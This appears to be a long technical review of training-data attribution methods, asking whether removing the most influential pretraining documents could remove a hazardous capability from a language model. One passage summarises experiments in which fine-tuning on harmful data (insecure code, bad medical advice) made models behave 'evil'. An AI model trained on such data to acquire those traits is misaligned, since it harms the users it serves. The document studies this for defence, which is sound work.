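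Even in the tail, the power law does not always fit. The researchers generated synthetic samples from each fitted law and counted how often these deviated from the law more than the real scores did. They cite a rule for rejecting the power law when this happens in 10% of cases or fewer. Two of the eight queries failed clearly, at 1%. One of these was the water query, so its exponent of 2.57 comes from a fit that fails the researchers' own test. A third query was at exactly 10%, which the rule would also reject, but they count it as a pass.

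### How far can the percentages be trusted?

The 12% to 52% range counts only positive scores, so random effects that largely cancel out in the model can make influence look more diffuse than it is. Grosse and colleagues know of no good way to correct for this.

To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose that all the mass in the top 1% is genuine and that half of the positive mass below it cancels. Removing that half raises the top 1%'s share from 12% to 21%, or from 52% to 68%. If nine-tenths of the lower mass cancels, the shares become 58% and 92%. Nobody has measured the cancelling fraction, so the same scores are consistent with both moderate and extreme concentration. Subtracting the total negative score would remove the excess only if the random effects were symmetric and no sequence truly made the answer less likely, and neither is safe to assume.

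A second limit is that the researchers scanned only part of the corpus. Five million sequences of 512 tokens come to about 2.6 billion tokens, which would be less than 1% of a 300-billion-token corpus, for example. The researchers acknowledge that the unscanned text probably contains sequences with higher scores than any in the sample. Under a power law, the highest score grows with the number of sequences N roughly as N^(1/a). If the highest score in a sample is 0.1 and the full corpus is 100 times as large, then with the exponent for the shutdown query, the highest score in the corpus would be around 3.6 under the density reading and around 0.75 under the other. So the absence of scores above 1 in the sample does not show that the corpus has none, particularly if the density reading, which gives the heavier tail, is correct.

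Results from a keyword search make large hidden scores less likely. For each query, the researchers also scored the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with it. For most queries, they estimated that a random scan of about 5 million sequences would find ten sequences as influential as the ten best from the keyword search. If the corpus held a few decisive passages worded like the query, the keyword search should have found them and easily beaten the random scan. It could still miss passages that are related only in meaning, which matter most in the larger models. The estimate also relies on the fitted power laws.

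The unit of counting also adds uncertainty, because the top 1% of whole documents could hold a higher or lower share of the influence than the top 1% of 512-token sequences.

### Small decisive sets in image classifiers

The clearest evidence that a few training examples can decide an output comes from image classification, where researchers can train thousands of models and measure the effect of leaving examples out.

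In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) trained 2,000 to 4,000 models per dataset, each on a random 70% of the training images. For every pair of a training image and a test image, they compared how often models trained with and without the training image classified the test image correctly. They counted a pair as high-influence if both images belonged to the same class, the training image raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points, and the models had memorised the training image. An image counted as memorised if leaving it out of training lowered the models' accuracy on it by at least 25 percentage points.

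| Dataset | Test images with at least one such training image | Of these, images with exactly one |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 33 (0.33% of the test set) | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 888 (8.88%) | 774 |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | 1,462 (2.92%) | 1,298 |

Strong dependence on one training image is real but uncommon. More than nine in ten CIFAR-100 test images had no single training image that passed the thresholds. Where such dependence exists, removing the influential training images mainly affects the test images that depend on them. Feldman and Zhang retrained on CIFAR-100 without the training images from the high-influence pairs, at most 1,015 of 50,000. Accuracy on the dependent test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. Accuracy on the whole test set fell only from 76.1% to 73.5%, and nearly all of that loss came from the dependent images.

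Their explanation is that large datasets contain many rare subgroups, some with only one training example, which a model must memorise to learn the subgroup. The strongest pairs were less interesting, because influences above 40 points almost always came from near-duplicates or photographs taken in the same session. If language models behave similarly, concentrated influence is most likely for a fact or technique that few documents describe, and unlikely for anything the corpus covers many times.

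In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) estimated how many training images must be removed to make a classifier get a particular test image wrong. They trained 300,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten classes. For each test image, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the classifier's margin (its score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong one) from which training images were used. Each training image's weight in this formula is its influence score. They then removed the images with the largest weights in growing batches, retrained after each removal, and estimated the point at which the average margin fell below zero.

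They did this for 300 random test images. For about half of them, removing 200 to 250 chosen training images (0.4% to 0.5% of the training set) was enough, and for a fifth, fewer than 40 were enough. Unlike the language-model scores, these estimates were tested by retraining new models without each estimated set, plus a 20% safety margin. For more than 90% of the test images, the new models got the image wrong.

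A set of images can be decisive without holding most of the influence on a classifier's answer, because the answer flips as soon as the margin crosses zero. If the margin was small to begin with, removing a few images can be enough. Answers on multiple-choice tests such as WMDP-Bio can flip in the same way, so removing data could in principle lower a model's score on borderline questions without taking away most of what it learned. The percentages also understate how much of the relevant data was removed. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, and the largest positive weights tend to belong to images of the same class as the test image, so 250 images may be about 5% of the directly relevant data.

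Measured concentration also depends on the quality of the ranking. Ilyas and colleagues repeated the search with other ways of ranking the training images, including influence functions and TracIn. With the best of these, flipping a fifth of the test images took more than 600 removals per image, compared with fewer than 40 with their own ranking. A poor ranking places decisive examples too far down the list, which here made influence look about fifteen times as diffuse as it is. The language-model figures could also overstate how diffuse influence is, since EK-FAC is only an approximation and nobody has trained thousands of large models to get a better ranking.

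The experiment does support adding up scores in a setting like this one. For removals of 10 to 1,280 images, the summed weights correlated at 0.96 with the actual change in margin, so they predicted well despite any interactions between images. The experiment did not test whether sums work as well for language models, whose training data contain far more near-copies.

### Later measurements in language models

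Neither of two language-model studies from 2026 updates the 2023 percentages, although both deal with how influence varies across training examples.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, trained two small GPT-2-style models, one on Wikipedia abstracts and the other on literary texts from Project Gutenberg. Their method briefly trains one copy of the finished model to make a generated sentence more likely and another copy to make it less likely, then ranks training samples by how much their loss differs between the two copies. The score is the absolute value of this difference, so it can't separate positive from negative influence or be used to calculate a share of positive influence.

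The evaluation by Berdoz and colleagues gives limited evidence about how widely influence is spread across samples. They trained the model for one more step on the k highest-ranked samples and measured how much the probability of the sentence changed. On Wikipedia, the change was 134% with one sample and 77% with twenty. On the literary texts, it rose from 98% with one sample to 471% with twenty. Their method also outperformed the alternatives there at larger k, which they attribute to influence on style usually being spread over several samples. They draw no matching conclusion about factual sentences. The evidence is noisy, since twenty random literary samples also changed the probability by 43%, and the literary corpus has only 2 million tokens.

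For four generated sentences, they also retrained the literary model without the 20, 50 or 100 top-ranked samples, which make up at most 0.6% of the training set. The loss on those sentences rose more than when they removed the samples chosen by three other methods. So the samples they ranked highest do affect these outputs, but the test doesn't measure how much influence the rest of the training set has.

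In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) study larger models, from the Pythia family, with up to 12 billion parameters. They score a training example by how far its update moves the parameters towards their final values, not by its influence on a single output. They report the distribution of scores in detail for the 1.4-billion-parameter model. Almost every sampled example moved that model's parameters closer to their final values during the first half of training, but near the end 8% to 10% moved them further away.

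This suggests that most training text contributes something to the finished model, but an example can do that without affecting a particular answer. Nishida and colleagues also sampled only 1,000 examples for each interval between saved checkpoints. The tail that Grosse and colleagues fitted begins at the top 0.01%, so only about one in ten samples of that size would include an example from it.

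## What happens to concentration when many questions are pooled into one capability?

A developer who wants to remove a capability needs one ranking of training documents for hundreds or thousands of test questions, but the measurements so far concern one answer at a time. Pooling the questions may leave influence as concentrated as it was for each question, or spread it over far more documents. The outcome depends on how many influential documents the questions share.

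### From no overlap to full overlap

Suppose 1,000 questions have the same total influence, and for each one, 50 documents out of 5 million account for half of it. The remaining documents share the other half equally.

If all the questions share the same 50 documents, those 50 also hold half the pooled mass. If no two questions share a document, it takes 50,000 documents to hold half. Between these extremes, the number is 50,000 divided by the number of questions that share each document, so it is 5,000 if ten questions share each one.

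Without overlap, the influential documents also stand out less. For its own question, each of the 50 scores 100,000 times as high as a background document. In the pooled ranking, it gets a high score from only that question, while a background document adds up small scores from all 1,000, so the ratio falls to about 100.

Adding up positive scores across questions cannot make influence more concentrated than it is for the average question. No set of k documents accounts for a larger share of a question's total influence than that question's own top k. The pooled top-k share can therefore at most equal the average of the separate top-k shares, and only if the same k documents rank highest for every question.

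A developer could instead add up each document's positive and negative scores across questions, then discard only the negative totals, so that random effects partly cancel. Over 1,000 questions, a document that helps equally with each one accumulates 1,000 times its single-question score, while independent noise typically grows only about 32-fold, the square root of 1,000. Pooling can therefore make documents that help with many questions easier to find, and can make influence look more concentrated than it did for any single question.

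### What facts and procedures share

The most direct evidence on overlap comes from *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Laura Ruis and colleagues. They studied two models from the AI company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they used EK-FAC to score 5 million documents of 512 tokens, sampled from across pretraining, against 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions.

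The factual questions were about facts such as the tallest mountain in the world, and each model got half of them right. The reasoning questions came in groups of 20. The smaller model did two-step arithmetic, the larger one solved linear equations, and both found the slope of a line through two points. The researchers chose reasoning tasks that the models solved at least 80% of the time, and measured influence on the whole answer, including its step-by-step working.

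They then correlated the scores of all 5 million documents for every pair of questions. The table shows how many pairs within a group had a higher correlation than the closest match they found outside the group.

| Questions | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 120 of 190 pairs | 138 of 190 pairs |
| Arithmetic | 84 of 190 | not tested |
| Linear equations | not tested | 34 of 190 |
| Facts | 5 of 780 | 0 of 780 |

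The average correlation between two slope questions was 0.32 for the 7B model, and individual pairs of reasoning questions reached 0.96. The average between two factual questions was 0.06 for the 7B model and 0.03 for the 35B model. Reasoning questions of different types mostly did not correlate, so the correlation is largely limited to questions that use the same procedure.

Correlations over all documents don't measure how much the top of the rankings overlaps, but the researchers also searched each slope question's top 100 for documents that show how to calculate a slope. For the 35B model, 8 such documents appeared 51 times, so each was in the top 100 for about six of the 20 questions on average. For the 7B model, 18 documents appeared 38 times, about two each. Both results fall between no overlap and full overlap.

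Some of the correlation comes from surface form rather than procedure. The most similar pair of factual questions, with a correlation of 0.63, asked for the chemical symbol for gold and the name for a housefly larva. They seem to be similar mainly because both answers were short and contained quotation marks. Ruis and colleagues also tried control questions that look like slope problems but give the answer away. These had a correlation of only 0.05 with the real slope questions, which suggests that surface form explains little of the slope result. For linear equations, the researchers concluded that surface form explains most of the correlation. Documents shared between questions because of surface form would take up places in a forget set without teaching anything hazardous.

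The top 500 documents contained the answer to 55% of factual questions for the 7B model and 30% for the 35B model. The researchers attribute the lower figure at 35B to more obscure questions, such as the year Yale's Beinecke Library opened. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. The researchers count only two reasoning answers at 7B, which would be 5% of 40 questions, so the 7.4% may be a percentage of fewer questions.

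For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found answers to reasoning steps in sampled documents outside the top 500. A search for documents that contain the answers would therefore find many of the influential documents for facts, but few of those for procedures. Even for facts, an English keyword list would miss some, because several answers appeared in Portuguese, French or Spanish text.

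A ranking from one model may also not be much use for another. On 36 questions put to both models, the two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.02. The highest was 0.19, on a question about the capital of Belgium, to which both models gave identical answers. So a developer probably can't save computation by using a small model to choose the forget set for a large one.

### How much each document matters, and what share the top holds

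To compare answers of different lengths, Ruis and colleagues divided each influence score by the information content of the answer, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives it. On this scale, a document at a given rank usually had less influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones. Influence also varied less across reasoning questions than across factual ones. The researchers infer that the models draw on a more general set of documents when reasoning and rely less on each one.

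For the 35B model, the distribution was slightly steeper for reasoning, even though the previous finding seems to imply a flatter one. The top documents held a larger share of the positive influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones. Both findings can be true. Suppose the top 500 documents contribute 3 out of 10 units of influence to a reasoning answer and 8 out of 40 to a factual one. Influence on the reasoning answer is more concentrated, at 30% against 20%, although its top documents contribute less. The share determines how many documents a cumulative-mass cutoff selects, while the size of the scores indicates how much removing them should change the answer.

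The difference in steepness is small. On a plot of log score against log rank, the top 500 documents had an average slope of −0.36 for reasoning questions the 35B model got right and −0.32 for factual ones. A power law with tail exponent a has a slope of −1/a, so the exponents are about 2.8 and 3.1. If these power laws held for all the positive scores, the top 1% of those scores would make up 5.2% and 4.4% of their total. For the 7B model, the difference disappeared when the analysis included questions it got wrong.

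They say the difference may be noise. For the reasoning question with the steepest slope, the top document was a page about a lunar eclipse in 1946, with no apparent connection to the question, and irrelevant documents were more common in the 35B rankings generally. But they add that noise should affect factual questions just as much. Another explanation they offer is that a model has to see a fact many times to memorise it, which would spread the influence over all the documents that state it.

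A more serious doubt is whether these methods can find the documents behind a procedure at all. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts and rules, so they knew which documents had taught each one. When each fact had one document, EK-FAC ranked that document first 70% of the time, but when each fact had 50, only 45% of them appeared in its top 50. For rules that sort objects by their attributes, none of the standard gradient-based methods recovered more than 32%.

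Part of the problem is that the usual score averages over a whole document, although only a few words contain the evidence. In one test, Yu and colleagues changed the loss function and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document, and the share of correct documents recovered by a simple gradient method rose from 1% to 100%. Some of the apparent spread of influence on procedures may therefore come from the scoring, though the test used fine-tuning on invented rules, which is very different from pretraining.

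The Cohere sample could also have missed a few rare documents from which the models learned to reason. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, because the documents they found were clearly relevant and the control questions did not show the same pattern.

### A hazard that needs both

A hazardous capability probably combines specific facts, such as the properties of one pathogen, with general procedures, such as laboratory technique. If the pattern found in arithmetic and trivia carries over, the facts would depend on many separate sets of documents, while each procedure would depend on one set shared across the questions that use it.

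Suppose 800 of the 1,000 questions are factual and share no documents. The other 200 test ten procedures, with 20 questions per procedure, and all the questions on one procedure share the same 50 documents. As before, each question's 50 documents hold half its influence. Half the pooled influence then comes from 40,000 factual documents and only 500 procedural ones.

The 500 procedural documents rank first because each contributes to 20 questions, but they account for only 10% of the pooled mass. Scores drop by a factor of 20 after these documents, and by a factor of about 100 after the 40,000 factual documents. A developer who stopped at the first drop would leave all the factual documents in the training data.

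The procedural documents are likely to be harder to give up. In the Cohere study, posts from StackExchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, were 50 to 62 times as common in the top 50 documents for reasoning questions as in the training data. Such text helps with many tasks besides calculating slopes. The equivalent for biology would be methods sections and laboratory manuals, which a model also needs for harmless biology. Each factual document may be easier to give up, but this example has 80 times as many of them.

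### Averaging, taking the maximum and normalising

So far every question has counted equally. Real influence scores can differ greatly in scale between questions, and the rule for combining them then affects which documents a developer removes. In this invented example, the developer has five documents and may remove two.

| Document | Fact 1 | Fact 2 | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| General textbook | 6 | 6 | 0.1 |
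| Report on fact 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Report on fact 2 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Protocol | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Review article | 4 | 5 | 0.1 |

Normalising here means dividing each score by its question's total (20, 20 and 1), so every question has the same total. Four ways of combining the scores give four different forget sets.

| Rule | Documents removed | Fact 1 influence removed | Fact 2 influence removed | Procedure influence removed |
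|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Textbook, report on fact 1 | 80% | 30% | 10% |
| Maximum | Both reports | 50% | 45% | 0% |
| Normalised average | Protocol, textbook | 30% | 30% | 90% |
| Normalised maximum | Protocol, report on fact 1 | 50% | 0% | 80% |

Without normalising, both rules leave the protocol in the training data, although it holds 80% of the influence on the procedure. Measured concentration also depends on the rule, since the top two documents hold 54% of the pooled mass under the plain average and 50% under the normalised average. A sum of maxima doesn't estimate any influence, so the maximum is better suited to a top-k cutoff than to a cumulative-mass cutoff.

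The right choice depends on how the hazard works. If someone needs every step to cause harm, it may be enough to remove one indispensable step completely, and the normalised maximum is good at finding documents that dominate one question. If each fact is dangerous by itself, the forget set has to cover all of them. The normalised average does that most evenly here, but it does so by removing the textbook, which ordinary users would probably miss most.

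Dai, Zhang and colleagues found that influence scores can be several orders of magnitude larger for some tasks than for others (*Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, 2025). They were choosing data to train on, the reverse of choosing a forget set. Scores for questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, were the highest and dominated the selection, but the extra data did not improve the model's MMLU results.

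Answer length may be part of the reason. Across six of the seven tasks, average influence was higher where answers were shorter, although this pattern did not hold for individual questions within a task. A test that mixes one-letter answers with long written protocols could therefore bias a forget set towards training data that helps with the one-letter answers.

To correct for scale, Dai and colleagues subtract the average score for each question and divide by the standard deviation. They compared several rules by selecting 10% of a fine-tuning dataset for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and averaging its results on seven tests:

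| How the data were selected | Average result |
|---|---|
| At random | 44.9 |
| Sum of scores | 44.6 |
| Maximum over single questions | 45.0 |
| The same, normalised | 45.6 |
| Normalised, with repeated rebalancing | 46.0 |

In the last version, the algorithm picks one example at a time and favours questions that the examples already chosen cover poorly. A developer could adapt this to removal by always looking next at the question with the most influence left. The differences between the rules are small. If no document has much real influence on a question, normalising scales up that question's scores and gives the noise in them as much weight as the real influence on other questions.

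The choice of rule made a bigger difference in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, which also concerns data to keep. Taking the maximum gave an average accuracy of 62.2%, compared with 58.2% for averaging. The scores were text similarities, so this result supports taking the maximum only indirectly.

Individual documents can also have scores on different scales. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, describe "globally influential" examples, which have such large gradients that they appear to influence every answer. These are often examples that the model predicts badly. Pooling would push them to the top of the ranking, where they would look like documents that all the questions share. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) reports that long, irrelevant documents often rank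 highly because of their large gradients, unless one scales all gradients to the same magnitude. With that scaling and an adjustment for curvature, the paper's method searched 365 million passages and, for 51.5% of facts, ranked a passage supporting the fact in the top ten.

### Scoring documents against a concept

Some researchers try to avoid pooling by scoring documents against the capability itself. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) starts from a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a concept, such as "evil" behaviour. It replaces the log-probability of an answer in the influence formula with the strength of the activation along that direction while the model processes a test prompt. The score still depends on the prompt, but it should depend less on the exact wording of one answer.

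They tested the method on fine-tuning data for two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. In each of four datasets, half the examples were harmless and half were harmful, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. They scored the examples, removed those with the highest scores and retrained the models. Removing the examples chosen by Concept Influence reduced the unwanted trait more than removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions.

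Training on only the top 10% to 20% of the data could make a model more "evil" than training on all of it. On the insecure-code data, the score rose from about 1% to roughly 10%. A small part of the data thus had a strong effect, but half the data was harmful by design, so this is weak evidence about concentration in a pretraining corpus.

Not counting the curvature estimate, Concept Influence takes 1,170 seconds per 1,000 examples, about as long as ordinary influence functions. Kowal and colleagues also tried a shortcut that measures only how strongly an example activates the concept direction, which took 57 seconds for the same number. At those speeds, one such set-up would need more than 18 years to process 500 million examples with the full method and about 11 months with the shortcut.

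The shortcut worked well when the harmful examples resembled the trait. It sometimes failed completely on a dataset of mathematical mistakes, which can make a model behave badly without containing anything "evil". A developer who used it on a biological hazard might likewise find text about pathogens but miss text about general laboratory procedures. A concept direction could also be harder to find for a capability than for a character trait, since a model may recognise a topic without being able to do anything with it.

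The researchers also grouped examples by the features they activate and added up each group's influence. For a prompt about revenge, ordinary influence functions gave the highest totals to groups such as "legal terms" and "tax relief", which matched incidental wording. Concept Influence favoured groups about criminality and conspiracy theories. Grouping changes the unit for measuring concentration. Influence could be spread over millions of documents and still come mostly from a few kinds of text, which a developer could find with a classifier.

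Questions can also be grouped. In *Uncovering Intrinsic Capabilities*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied models that process images and text. They clustered test tasks by how learning each one changed the model's parameters, and found three underlying capabilities: recognising things, relating them in space and reasoning with symbols. They averaged influence within each cluster and let a training example belong to more than one cluster if its scores were nearly tied. For a hazard, this would mean ranking training examples separately for each procedure, which fits the finding that questions share documents mainly when they need the same procedure. Grouping would help little with facts, because each fact would still need its own documents.

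## Does removing the top-ranked documents remove the capability?

A developer can choose a forget set by ranking documents by influence and applying a cutoff. This implicitly predicts that a model retrained without those documents will lose their combined influence. The prediction adds up scores that each describe the removal of a single document, so it can be badly wrong when the model can learn the same thing from several documents. Few researchers have tested it by retraining a language model without the top-ranked documents, and the tests below all use small models and harmless text.

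### When scores do not add up

Suppose a corpus states a fact in 100 near-identical documents, and a model needs any 10 of them to learn it. If the developer removes one, the model still learns the fact from the other 99, so that document's leave-one-out effect is zero. The same is true of every other document, so the 100 effects add up to zero, even though the model wouldn't learn the fact if all 100 were removed. To prevent the model from learning it, the developer would have to remove at least 91.

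Every cutoff rule fails in this case. The 100 documents have no influence mass, so a cumulative-mass cutoff leaves them all in the training data. If the developer found 50 of them by keyword search and retrained without them, the model could still state the fact, and the 50 documents would appear to have had no effect.

Real learning is probably more gradual. Suppose instead that n copies raise the log-probability of the answer by 10 × (1 − e^(−n/10)). The first ten copies then add 6.3, and later ones add less and less. With 100 copies in the corpus, each has an influence score of e^(−10), or about 0.00005.

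| Copies removed | Loss predicted by adding scores | Actual loss of log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| 50 | 0.002 | 0.07 |
| 90 | 0.004 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 10.0 |

The scores are right for one document and about 2,200 times too low for all of them together.

The sum can also be too high. If a procedure is split between two documents and each half is useless without the other, removing either document removes the whole procedure. In the next table, the capability is always worth 10 units.

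| What the two documents contain | Sum of the two scores | Effect of removing both |
|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated facts worth 5 each | 5 + 5 = 10 | 10 |
| The same fact twice | 0 + 0 = 0 | 10 |
| Two halves of one procedure | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 |

When choosing a forget set, underestimating the influence of redundant documents is more dangerous than overestimating the influence of an indispensable one. Underestimating redundant documents leaves the sources of a hazardous fact in the corpus. Overestimating an indispensable document does less harm because removing it does remove the procedure.

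Gradient-based scores also have a problem with text the model has learned well. Yu and colleagues write the gradient of the standard loss on a token as (1 − p) times the gradient of the negative log-odds, where p is the probability the model gives that token. The factor (1 − p) is 0.5 when p = 0.5 and 0.01 when p = 0.99. The words that state a well-learned fact therefore add almost nothing to a document's score, while words the model predicts badly keep most of their weight. This may partly explain why the famous first sentence of *Anna Karenina* had such low scores.

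Repetition does not always shrink scores, however. *MathaMAGICal* kept the amount of arithmetic text fixed and cut the number of distinct problems from 1,500 to 50, which raised the average number of repeats from about 7 to about 173. The scores grew and agreed less between training runs. The model also learned less well, so this experiment mixes the effect of repetition with the effect of having fewer distinct problems.

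### The best documents may not make the best set

The developer wants the set of k documents whose joint removal weakens the capability most. Choosing the k highest-scoring documents finds that set if the documents' effects are additive, but can miss it completely if they aren't.

Suppose document A is the only source of 3 units of a capability, document D is the only source of 1 unit, and documents B and C both state a fact that contributes 10 units. If each document's score is the loss from removing it alone, A scores 3, D scores 1, and B and C score 0 because each still supplies the fact when the other is removed. A developer who can remove only two documents and picks the highest-scoring ones removes A and D, which eliminates 4 units. Removing B and C would have eliminated 10.

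Trying every combination is impractical, since there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 documents out of 100. It takes less compute to remove the top document, rescore the rest and repeat. In the example above this doesn't help, because D still outranks B and C after A is removed. It works better when learning is gradual. Under the formula for the 100 copies, each removal raises the scores of the remaining copies by about 10%, so after 50 removals they score almost 150 times as high as at the start. But updating the scores properly means retraining the model after each removal.

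It is easier to group near-copies before scoring and keep or remove each group as a whole. This handles reprints and mirrored web pages but not documents that convey the same fact in different words.

Sindlinger and colleagues list theoretical objections to the leave-one-out measure, including that it misses group effects. Common ways of checking scores can miss them too. Researchers usually remove random subsets of the training data, retrain, and compare the measured change in loss with the sum of the scores. If the corpus contains 100 copies of a fact, removing a random 1% of the corpus takes out one copy on average. Even removing a random half leaves about 50, and the chance of fewer than ten remaining is around one in 10^18. Scores could therefore pass such a test almost perfectly and still fail to predict that removing all 100 copies would remove the fact.

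### How well do scores predict retraining?

The most detailed check of this kind in a model acquiring a skill is *MathaMAGICal*. The researchers trained models with 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch, so they knew exactly where the arithmetic came from. Half the main training corpus was filtered web text. The other half contained arithmetic in four formats, which they call families:

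- worked examples, which set out a problem and solve it step by step
- primitive facts, such as 88 × 2 = 176, which are single operations
- verbal procedures, which describe the steps in words
- code traces, which assign each result to a variable.

The models saw several two-step calculations, such as multiplying and then adding, but never adding and then multiplying. The test had 200 problems of that missing type, such as adding 45 to 7 and multiplying the result by 3. Models trained without arithmetic solved none of them, while the main 152-million-parameter model solved all 200 after a third of its training.

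MAGIC scores training text by working backwards through the training run, but it failed over the full run of the 86-million-parameter model. The quantity it carries backwards grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, which compounds to a factor of at least 10^52 over 30,518 steps, and almost 45% of the scores overflowed. Capping the growth made every score finite, but in two runs the capped scores had rank correlations of only 0.17 and 0.22 with the retraining results. With 12 retrained models per run, neither figure is distinguishable from chance.

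The scores worked much better over short stretches of training. The researchers took four checkpoints of the 152-million-parameter model, trained each for 100 more steps on 25,600 new blocks of 512 tokens, and scored only those blocks. They then repeated the 100 steps 48 times from each checkpoint, leaving out a different random 1% of the blocks each time.

| Problems solved at the checkpoint, out of 200 | Median rank correlation with retraining |
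|---|---|
| 0 | 0.991 |
| 17 | 0.863 |
| 89 | 0.992 |
| 174 | 0.991 |

Simple gradient similarity, computed at the checkpoint, reached correlations of only 0.21 and 0.13 in the two 152-million-parameter windows where it was tested. Correlations were also low in longer windows. In one series of tests on the smaller model, the correlation was between 0.57 and 0.94 at 100 steps, 0.28 at 200 and −0.08 at 400. Batch size also matters, and the experiments don't fully separate its effect from that of window length.

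The high correlations are for very small changes in loss. Removing 1% of the blocks typically changed the loss by 0.08% in the first window and by about 1.1% in the last two. Removing a forget set has to produce a far larger change over a whole training run, and the removed documents are not a random sample.

The block rankings also hardly carry over between runs, with rank correlations never above 0.09. MAGIC calculates a block's effect given the exact training order and the model's state when it trained on that block, both of which differ between runs. A developer who removes documents and pretrains again from a new random start can't assume that the old ranking still applies.

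Averaging over many runs should reduce this problem, but it does not make single-document scores accurate. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, trained GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) on 1,024 Wikipedia passages. They picked 50 passages at random before scoring anything, retrained the model without each one in turn, and repeated this with 50 seeds, for a total of 2,550 training runs. After averaging over the seeds, they found a mean rank correlation of 0.40 between their scores and the measured effects, compared with 0.36 for LoGRA, an older method. The scores do give information about single documents, but with a lot of error even in a corpus this small.

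### Removing a whole kind of document

The short-window tests removed random blocks, but in a separate experiment *MathaMAGICal* removed blocks by family. It started from the checkpoint at which the 152-million-parameter model could solve 17 problems, removed 3,200 of the 25,600 blocks, and trained the model on the rest for eight passes. Removing 3,200 blocks eliminates an entire arithmetic family but only a quarter of the web text.

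The second column of the table shows each family's share of the 5% of blocks with the most helpful scores in the matching 100-step window. The results are averages over three runs.

| Blocks removed | Share of the top 5% | Problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 33% | 0 |
| Primitive facts | 27% | 126 |
| Code traces | 17% | 139 |
| Verbal procedures | 15% | 144 |
| A quarter of the web text | 8% (for all web text) | 163 |
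| Random blocks | not applicable | 148 |

Without the worked examples, the model solved no problems in any of the three runs. With primitive facts removed, it solved 22 fewer problems than with random removal. The results for code traces and verbal procedures were too close to random removal to count as real differences. Removing web text improved performance, but this may only be because the remaining data contained a higher proportion of arithmetic. The smaller model also solved no problems without worked examples, compared with 45 after random removal. Two versions of it that had a separate pretraining phase without arithmetic also solved none without worked examples.

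Yet such a collapse was hard to predict from the individual scores. Worked examples were overrepresented among the most harmful blocks nearly as strongly as among the most helpful ones, and the family's average score was close to zero. Adding up all the family's scores, positive and negative, would therefore have predicted almost no change from removing it. This prediction fails partly because training for eight passes without a whole family is a much bigger intervention than the one the scores estimate.

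Counting only the most helpful blocks predicted the damage from removal better. Ranking the four arithmetic families by their share of these blocks gives the same order as ranking them by the damage from removing each family. This is some support for leaving negative scores out of the influence mass, although the two rankings of four families would match by chance one time in 24.

In this experiment, influence was concentrated in one kind of document but not in particular documents. The worked examples, which made up one-eighth of the blocks, were indispensable as a group, but a cutoff applied to individual scores would not have identified that group. The top 5% of the ranking is 1,280 blocks, of which about 420 would be worked examples, so removing them would leave 87% of the worked examples in the training data. The random-removal runs also took out about 400 worked examples each, and those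 models still solved 148 problems on average. Removing the 420 top-ranked examples would matter more only if they were unusually influential, and the instability of the block rankings suggests they are not.

A classifier could find such a family, but the developer would first have to know what belongs in it. Here the researchers wrote the four families themselves. A real corpus has no such labels, and its text on virology could be grouped by topic, format, source or difficulty.

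The zero is also seriously ambiguous, because worked examples were the only family in the same format as the test. The trained models depended heavily on format, solving up to 99% of a set of problems in a familiar notation and at most 2% of the same problems in ordinary English. The model without worked examples may therefore have lost the ability to answer in the test format but kept much of its arithmetic. It solved 17 problems before the blocks were removed and none afterwards, which would fit forgetting the format. Removing primitive facts still did some damage, and this is better evidence that arithmetic itself was affected, because those facts share neither the format nor the two-step structure of the test.

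The same confusion could arise with a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. Removing pages of exam questions from the training data might lower a model's score without removing its knowledge of the biology. Asking the same questions in several formats would help reveal this.

Attribution within one stage of training can also miss what earlier text contributed. The researchers pretrained one 86-million-parameter model on code and another on web text, with no arithmetic in either dataset, then gave both the same 800 steps of arithmetic training. The model pretrained on code solved 130 problems, and the other solved 26. Attribution scores from the arithmetic stage don't measure the effect of the code, which caused this difference.

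### Removing the top of the ranking

Li and colleagues also directly tested removing the highest-ranked text. They scored all 232,585 blocks of a Wikipedia corpus for each of ten held-out passages, then removed the top blocks for one passage at a time and retrained GPT-2 small with three seeds per removal. For comparison, they removed the same number of blocks from the bottom of the ranking. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting the passage. The last column below is calculated from their results.

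| Blocks removed | Perplexity change, top blocks | Perplexity change, bottom blocks | Rise per 1,000 further top blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (0.06%) | +0.87 | −0.07 | 6.8 |
| 2,325 (1%) | +2.87 | −0.68 | 0.9 |
| 23,258 (10%) | +7.87 | −2.65 | 0.24 |
| 58,146 (25%) | +13.11 | −4.25 | 0.15 |

The ranking clearly orders blocks by how much they help the model with the passage. Removing blocks from the top made the model worse at the passage, and removing them from the bottom made it better. Removing the first 128 blocks did about 45 times as much damage per block as removing those between 10% and 25% of the way down the ranking.

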